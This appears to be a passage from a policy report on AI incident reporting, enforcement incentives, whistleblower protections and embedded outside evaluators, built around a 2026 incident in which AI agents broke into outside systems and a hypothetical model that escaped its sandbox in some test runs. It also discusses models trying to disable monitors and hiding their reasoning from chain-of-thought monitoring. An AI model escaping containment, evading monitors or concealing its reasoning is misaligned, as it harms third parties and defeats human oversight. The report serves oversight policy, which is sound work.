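If companies have to report only incidents that cause serious harm, regulators learn about dangers too late and from too few cases. Suppose one sandbox escape in 100 causes serious harm. After 50 escapes, there would still be a 61% chance that none had caused serious harm, and the regulator would have received no reports. If companies also had to report near misses, it would have 50 cases to learn from.

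The Code of Practice defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but didn't. Developers need to provide data on near misses only in a report on a serious incident, so a developer that has had only near misses doesn't have to report them. Larkfield's one escape, which hurt nobody, would probably go unreported under all four laws.

The main argument against including near misses is that they could overwhelm the regulator with reports. A large developer may run millions of agents, so even a rare fault would produce thousands of cases. Arnold and Llerena suggest periodic reports for less urgent matters and would let companies combine and anonymise them. One workable system would require companies to report within 72 hours if a model reaches somebody else's system, and to send a quarterly count of attempts that their own defences stopped. The regulator could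 then ask for details of a sample of those attempts.

### Penalties that teach firms not to look

A duty to report incidents can discourage monitoring, much as a duty to publish results can discourage testing. Jennifer Arlen analysed this problem for corporate crime in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994). A firm that searches for wrongdoing prevents some of it but also makes the government more likely to learn of the rest, so harsher penalties can lead firms to search less.

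Suppose Larkfield can search its old logs for $1 million, and there is a one-in-four chance that they contain evidence of a break-in. If it finds a break-in, reporting it will cost $8 million in penalties and lost business. Searching therefore costs an average of $1 million + 0.25 × $8 million, or $3 million. If Larkfield doesn't search, an outsider has a one-in-five chance of revealing any break-in, and the company will then pay a larger penalty, F. Not searching costs an average of 0.25 × 0.2 × F, or 0.05F. Larkfield will search only if F is above $60 million.

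If the regulator waives the fine for companies that report promptly, and reporting then costs only $2 million, the average cost of searching falls to $1.5 million. Larkfield will then search if F is above $30 million. The regulator can encourage searching by being more lenient with companies that report, imposing harsher penalties on companies that hide or ignore incidents, or making outsiders more likely to discover incidents. The American laws offer no reduction for prompt reporting, and their maximum penalties are far below either threshold for F.

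Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's Audit Policy, a company that finds a violation through its own systematic checks, reports it within 21 days and repairs it can avoid the punitive part of the fine, though it must still pay back any money it saved by breaking the rules. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had immunity from prosecution for them, and also if regulators had recently inspected the facilities or taken enforcement action against them. Leniency seems to work best when companies think the regulator might find the violation anyway.

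Short and Toffel later found, in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), that facilities that reported their own violations then improved their compliance. Reporting may not have caused the improvement, because more careful companies may have been more likely to report. Even so, a self-report gives regulators a reason to inspect a facility less often.

The Code of Practice states that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* compares this with the EU's data protection rules, under which reporting a breach doesn't automatically lead to sanctions, but cautions that the principle may not hold in practice. A clearer rule would bar fines for inadvertent incidents that a company reports on time. It shouldn't affect victims' claims for damages, or companies would have even less reason to prevent harm.

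Lenient treatment won't help if a company is free not to look for risks, so Arnold and Llerena want the law to set minimum requirements for risk assessments. From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. An auditor who checks a random sample of logs could find incidents that the company missed or chose not to look for.

### What regulators had done by December 2026

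Nobody outside government can yet say how many reports developers have made under SB 53. The Office of Emergency Services must produce anonymised summaries from 1 January 2027, and no penalty under the law appears to be public. In Europe, the Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models only on 2 August 2026. It doesn't appear to have announced a fine for a missing report or published how many reports it has received.

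The lack of known penalties is therefore weak evidence about compliance. Companies may be reporting properly, the definitions may cover almost no incidents, or regulators may not have checked.

American authorities have acted mostly under older laws. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. Axios reported that the inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. The commission can demand internal documents and can treat a false promise about safety as a deceptive business practice, whether or not an incident meets a state's definition. It has not announced any findings.

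An inquiry like this can make concealing an incident much riskier for the people involved. In 2016, hackers stole the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers while the commission was already investigating the company's security. Uber's security chief, Joe Sullivan, arranged to pay the hackers $100,000 and treated the theft as part of the company's bug bounty program. In 2022, a jury convicted him of obstructing the commission's investigation. A manager at an AI company deciding how to classify a break-in should ask the lawyers whether a request from the commission covers it.

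California's attorney general has gone further by suing OpenAI over its safety record. A court may eventually decide whether the company's 80 alleged incidents happened as the state describes.

The state laws may not last in their current form. IAPP describes a White House executive order meant to limit them through Justice Department lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. All three states allow a developer to follow an approved federal reporting standard instead, if that standard is at least as strict as their own. A single federal report would save companies work, and it could cover security matters that a state agency has little ability to judge.

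California's first summary of incident reports will help show whether its definition of a critical safety incident works. OpenAI alone has notified more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity. If the summary includes only a few critical safety incidents across the industry, legislators will have good reason to replace the clause on deception with one about unauthorised access.

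## Protecting and using whistleblowers

Employees may know about a danger long before their company has to report it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter from twenty Democratic members of Congress, which cites The New York Times. According to the letter, months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models in tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

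In late October, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the break-in more than 30 hours ahead. The company might not have been able to build equally good monitors when the two employees spoke up. But even a few hours' notice would have given staff a chance to stop the agents.

Whistleblowers are current or former workers who report suspected wrongdoing or danger, inside the firm or to outsiders. They can lose their salaries and reputations for speaking up. At an AI company, they can also lose unvested shares, which the company has promised them but will deliver only if they stay until a set date.

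Suppose Larkfield's tester earns $400,000 a year and has $1.5 million of unvested shares. If she took the four alarming runs to a regulator and Larkfield fired her, she would lose the shares and perhaps six months' pay, a total of $1.7 million. If she thinks there is a 40% chance of being fired for reporting, her expected loss is $680,000. The hospital that the model might break into would benefit from her report but wouldn't pay her.

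Well-known researchers can find another job quickly. Jan Leike, who co-led an OpenAI team working on how to control future AI, resigned in May 2024, publicly criticised the company for paying too little attention to safety, and joined Anthropic that month. For people like him, shares probably matter more than salary, while a contractor or junior tester may have to worry about both.

### What studies of fraud have found

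Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales examined 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 for *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010). Of the cases that the companies did not reveal themselves, employees exposed about 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) 7%.

Of those employees whose names became known, 82% said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had lost much of their responsibility because they spoke up. This figure is based on the employees' own accounts and excludes everyone who kept quiet for fear of the same treatment.

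Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Health-care companies often bill the government, and under the False Claims Act a person who exposes fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Health care differs from other industries in other ways too, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

Better evidence on rewards comes from *Cash-for-Information Whistleblower Programs* (2021), in which Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos studied lawsuits under the same act, using court decisions that changed whistleblowers' financial incentives. When the incentives were stronger, people filed more lawsuits and the government investigated for longer. The government also joined a larger share of the cases, and a larger share ended in a settlement. If the money had mainly attracted baseless claims, those shares should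 have fallen.

Firms seem to behave better after a whistleblowing allegation. Jaron Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017) studied firms whose employees had complained to the US government about retaliation. Compared with similar firms, the accused firms became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. They may have improved only because the authorities were now watching them.

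Most employees who speak up do so inside the company. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), by Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch, draws on records of more than a million internal reports from a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. Companies whose staff used the hotline more had fewer lawsuits and smaller fines. In a 2018 summary, Stubben and Welch linked a one-standard-deviation rise in use (a large but ordinary difference between companies) to 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. Well-run companies may get more reports because their staff trust them. Even so, Larkfield's directors shouldn't take a lack of hotline reports as good news.

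Heese and Pérez-Cavazos also studied workplace safety, which is closer to the AI problem than fraud. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing* (2021), they found that employees made more safety complaints to the regulator when states raised unemployment benefits, which made losing a job less painful. Unemployment benefits would barely help Larkfield's tester, who stands to lose $1.5 million in shares. A comparable protection for her would be a rule that her shares keep vesting until a court or regulator decides whether Larkfield fired her for the report.

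### When nobody has broken the law

Most of this research concerns conduct that was already illegal. An accountant who finds invented sales can point to the law that forbids them, and a regulator can check the invoices. Larkfield's tester, by contrast, has found that a model escaped from its sandbox once in 200 runs. Larkfield may not have broken any law, and experts could reasonably disagree about how dangerous the model is.

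Rewards are also harder to arrange. The False Claims Act pays whistleblowers out of money the government recovers, but a company that lawfully trains a dangerous model owes the government nothing. SB 53 offers no reward. Even if California paid the tester 30% of the largest fine available under the law, she would get $300,000, less than half of her expected loss.

She is also more likely to be wrong than an accountant who finds a false invoice. In the earlier screening example, two out of three alarms were false. An employee who went to a newspaper after every alarm would soon lose credibility, and might damage a company that had done nothing wrong. She needs someone outside Larkfield who can keep a secret, understand the logs and order more tests. A securities regulator does roughly this job for fraud, but no American agency yet does it for dangerous AI projects.

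### OpenAI's exit agreements and the warnings of 2024

Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise it and to keep that promise secret. Those who refused risked losing vested shares, as the news site Vox revealed in May 2024. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left in April, did not sign, although he believed refusing would cost him about 85% of his family's net worth.

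Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he hadn't known about the clause and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Vox then reported that company documents with his signature gave OpenAI that power. OpenAI dropped the clause and released most former employees from their promises. The threat may have kept some former employees quiet even if OpenAI never carried it out, but nobody knows which ones.

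In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protections were inadequate because they focus on illegal acts, while many AI risks were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop enforcing promises not to criticise the company, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked that staff be free to go public without punishment if those channels failed, so long as they avoided releasing trade secrets unnecessarily.

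A month later, whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had made staff give up their right to government rewards and get the company's permission before giving information to federal authorities. An SEC rule forbids companies from obstructing anyone from reporting possible securities violations. In 2023 the agency fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for making departing employees waive their right to rewards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and the SEC doesn't appear to have announced any action against it.

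OpenAI had also fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, in April 2024. By his account, he wrote a memo about weak security, shared it with board members after a serious incident, and received a formal warning for doing so. OpenAI later dismissed him for sending a planning document to three outside researchers. He said he had removed the sensitive parts and that seeking such feedback was normal at the time. OpenAI said the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal.

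His warning about security looks better supported now than it did then. NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* cites five people who say that staff raised such concerns with executives and the board before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details of many projects. But this doesn't settle why OpenAI fired him, because he could have been right about security and still have broken a rule by sending a document outside the company.

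Other employees have chosen to leave, including Jacob Coxon and David Robinson in 2026. Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, days after METR published its report on the Hugging Face agents. He warned publicly that some AI researchers believed their products had a meaningful chance of wiping out humanity. NDTV reported that he left before his shares had vested, which makes his sincerity easier to believe but doesn't make his estimate of the danger more accurate.

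Amodei and Altman endorsed slowing frontier development within days of Coxon's resignation, although the Hugging Face incident had already put them under pressure. Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that companies respond to public criticism partly because they fear their staff will come to see them as the bad guys and leave. This fear gives hard-to-replace researchers some power even when no law protects them. But when they leave, the company loses people who might have noticed the next danger sign.

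### The three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Wang co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases and helped popularise the idea of "pacing" AI development.

The dispute began with a technical question. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is planning something it shouldn't, as OpenAI's investigators did after the Hugging Face incident. Newer designs might let models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which could make them more capable but harder to monitor.

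*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published in Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of what followed. Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood Research, had drafted a proposal for AI companies to avoid such designs. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar one. Balesni says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive. He also says he sent Greenblatt a version without company secrets, after OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt.

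On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but its thinking less visible. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks, OpenAI began investigating the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had used disappearing messages in Signal chats with Greenblatt. A week later, OpenAI called the three to separate meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

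Each researcher gives a different reason for the dismissal. Korbak wrote that OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave him no details and put nothing in writing, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Balesni said OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said OpenAI fired her for repeatedly opening an executive's email.

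Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, that they were the source for The Information, and point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. Wang had received access to the executive's inbox for recruiting and later asked the IT department to remove her access, but the department failed to do so. When she accidentally opened a sensitive email, she told the executive within minutes. Korbak says that OpenAI was still writing its rules for working with outsiders when he worked with METR.

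OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it reached this conclusion after a thorough investigation. OpenAI told NPR, in an article carried by KJZZ, that the researchers had violated its policies more than once and that their misconduct went beyond their work with an outside group. It told the Journal that staff did not have approval to use Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. It said the access itself was not the problem in Wang's case.

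OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three researchers mishandled, who received it or which written rule they broke. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI has also referred to a further breach of trust without explaining it. The researchers have heard rumours about a board-level memo, but they say OpenAI never raised it with them.

Wiblin thinks the reasons look like pretexts, because they were weak and differed from person to person although OpenAI fired all three at the same hour. That suspicion is fair, but one leak investigation could well have uncovered three different violations, and a company would naturally act on them together. OpenAI may also be keeping quiet to protect a colleague's privacy or to prepare for a lawsuit. Nearly 400 OpenAI employees signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter, and nobody has reported that OpenAI dismissed the rest, so Wang's signature alone probably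 doesn't explain her dismissal.

The disappearing messages hurt both sides by erasing the record that could have shown whether the researchers shared anything secret. Korbak calls such messages basic security practice in Silicon Valley, which is reasonable for people who may be targets of hackers.

An outsider could learn a lot from how OpenAI treated other employees who used Signal. If it had previously overlooked employees discussing recruiting or sales there, the rule looks like an excuse, but if it regularly fired people for the same conduct, its account becomes more convincing. OpenAI could show the evidence in confidence to someone independent of its managers and publish that person's conclusion without revealing any model designs.

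Whatever the reason for the dismissals, they may have made other employees less willing to speak up. Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are now afraid to talk to outside groups or to raise safety concerns. OpenAI says it "strongly" agrees with the letter's recommendations, which include clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. Publishing those rules would take OpenAI little effort, and employees would no longer have to guess what could get them fired.

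### Whether California law protected them

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. To claim that protection, each researcher would have to show that OpenAI punished them for reporting a danger covered by the law to a recipient listed in it.

The law covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. All three probably qualify, given their work on alignment, safety cases and the Hugging Face investigation. An engineer who noticed the same danger while repairing a data centre probably would not.

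The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated SB 53, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. A warning that a particular model had tried to disable its monitors would be more likely to qualify than a warning that a whole class of designs would make future models harder to monitor, which might be too general.

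The biggest obstacle is that legal protection depends on who receives the disclosure. SB 53 protects disclosures to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over the employee, or a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. METR and Redwood Research don't fit any of these categories, even when they are working on an investigation that OpenAI invited them to join. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI, quoted by Nolan, knows of no law that protects disclosures to outside safety organisations and thinks there probably shouldn't be one.

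The researchers would have a better case if they could show that OpenAI fired them for what they said inside the company. Balesni raised the proposal with a senior executive, and Korbak complained internally that METR would not get enough access. An employee only has to show that a protected disclosure contributed to the dismissal. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have fired the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. In court, OpenAI would probably have to produce the facts it has withheld so far.

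No such lawsuit appears to be public. In their letter, members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why this was grounds for dismissal. No answer appears to be public. California's attorney general sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena at about the time of the dismissals, but Nolan reports that it concerned cybersecurity incidents and risks. The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry is about AI safety practices, not the three researchers.

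SB 53 may do more good for people who haven't yet spoken. It forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, so OpenAI could not now use its old exit agreement against someone who went to the attorney general. Large developers must provide an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and share the reports with officers and directors at least every quarter. Larkfield's tester could use that channel to reach the directors without going through the chief executive. But if she is the only person who read the 200 logs, anyone who reads her report will know she wrote it.

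### European and federal protection

European rules protect more people, but only if they report a breach of the law. A 2019 EU directive protects employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who report breaches in certain areas of EU law, and it has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They can report to the company or directly to the authorities. They can go public if the authorities fail to act in time, or immediately if they have reasonable grounds to believe that the public faces an imminent or manifest danger. A researcher in California who works under an American contract may find it hard to rely on these protections.

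In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced a federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act. It would go further than SB 53 by protecting reports of a substantial and specific danger even when the risk falls below SB 53's threshold of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

| | SB 53 | EU directive and AI Act | Proposed federal act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, applicants and former staff | Current and former employees and contractors |
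| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | A breach of the AI Act | A breach of federal law involving AI, a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger, or security flaws that could let someone steal the technology |
| Whom they can tell | Managers, colleagues able to investigate, the attorney general, federal authorities | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | The company, regulators, the US attorney general, Congress |
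| A private chat with METR | Not protected | Probably not protected | Not protected |
| Status | In force since January 2026 | In force for the AI Act since August 2026 | Apparently not enacted |

The federal bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, and its sponsors would then have to reintroduce it. Congress could also weaken the existing protection. Wiblin warns that Anthropic's draft federal bill would have overridden most of the main state AI laws, though the company has promised to rewrite that part. Employees who plan to rely on SB 53's whistleblower rules should check whether any new federal law overrides them.

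Anthropic's staff gained another form of protection when the company listed its shares in November. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud to a supervisor, Congress or a federal agency. If Anthropic falsely told investors that it had had no serious incidents, an employee who knew otherwise could report the statement. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties when they exceed $1 million. Neither the protection nor the payments help an employee whose company takes a dangerous risk but describes it honestly.

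### Leaks that do harm

AI companies have good reason to guard their model designs. If Astra's technique makes models more capable and harder to monitor, a rival that learned how it works could build a similar model with weaker safeguards. Korbak and colleagues make a similar point when they say the article in The Information undermined their work. A leak can therefore speed up the race that a safety researcher wants to slow down.

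Some people inside a company may also have motives unrelated to safety. On 13 October, the US Justice Department announced that federal agents had charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, then an OpenAI engineer, with hiding an audio recorder in an executive conference room. NDTV reports that he was in regular contact with a Saudi royal who was trying to recruit him for a new AI company. A court has yet to decide whether he is guilty, but no sensible whistleblower law would protect what he allegedly did.

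Most danger signs don't involve secrets of this kind. Larkfield's tester can tell a regulator that the model looked for a way out in four of 200 runs without revealing anything about how Larkfield built it.

Disclosure is harder in the case that worried Balesni, where the design itself is the danger. An employee could still describe the design's effect without explaining how it works, for example by reporting that a new model writes down only half as much of its reasoning as the last one. If a regulator needs the details, the employee can give them in confidence. Federal law already gives people immunity from trade-secret claims when they confidentially tell a government official or a lawyer about a suspected violation of law. Congress could extend that immunity to reports of serious dangers that break no law.

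### Putting evaluators inside the company

A company can depend less on whistleblowers if it lets outsiders examine internal information directly. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and internal tools much like those of its own risk assessment staff. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants evaluators to see that information and publish their reasoned conclusions.

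The right to publish matters as much as access. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the resulting post. Anthropic gave up such a veto in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can ask METR to remove only certain kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model architecture. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR can tell readers what kind of information Anthropic removed and whether METR thinks the removal was justified.

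The terms looked less generous in practice. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the post, which seems broader than the categories announced in October. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other developers.

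Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. That is still better than trusting Anthropic's own judgement, and METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know what is missing. A second evaluator with the same access could check METR's reasoning without making any more information public.

OpenAI has moved more slowly. Altman promised on 12 September to match Anthropic's commitment to employee-like access. OpenAI then ran a pilot in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing its monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, according to METR. OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Mowshowitz sets out their terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

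| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Models, risks, incidents and safety practices, with six staff | Its own assessments without approval, subject to redactions | CNA; METR |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, pilot | Internal monitoring, for three weeks | Findings, some of which OpenAI redacted | METR; Hindustan Times |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, with six people for four months | Two reports; OpenAI can redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Mowshowitz |
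| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Terms unclear | Mowshowitz |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally | Mowshowitz |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Some findings; the work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers | Mowshowitz |

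These projects could produce valuable findings, and no law forced OpenAI to agree to them. But Mowshowitz points out that the evaluators have no access to the company's internal messages and can talk only to certain people. None of them is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. The three fired researchers see the agreements as a retreat from Altman's promise. The restriction on Transluce is especially unfortunate because the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was internal.

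Evaluators also need a company's permission for access, so they may hesitate to criticise it harshly. METR said in August that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, which should make it easier for METR to turn down bad terms. But a company could still refuse to renew an evaluator's access after an embarrassing report. The White House accord commits its signatories to outside evaluation, but it doesn't let an outsider demand a particular record. A law could guarantee evaluators access for a fixed term and let them report a serious danger to a regulator without the company's permission.

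Evaluators inside a company still need employees to tell them where to look. A team of six can't read everything a company of thousands produces, but the tester who saw the escape knows which four logs to open. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR much as they would to colleagues, although Hindustan Times reports that model architectures are off limits. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

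California could make these conversations safer by adding approved evaluators to SB 53's list of protected recipients. The evaluators would have to keep trade secrets confidential but could report a danger to the attorney general. This would also answer part of Bullock's objection, because employees would not gain a right to send secrets to any outside group they chose. Larkfield could adopt the same rule by contract now. It would tell staff in writing which evaluators they may speak to and which channel to use, and keep the messages so that they are available in any later dispute.
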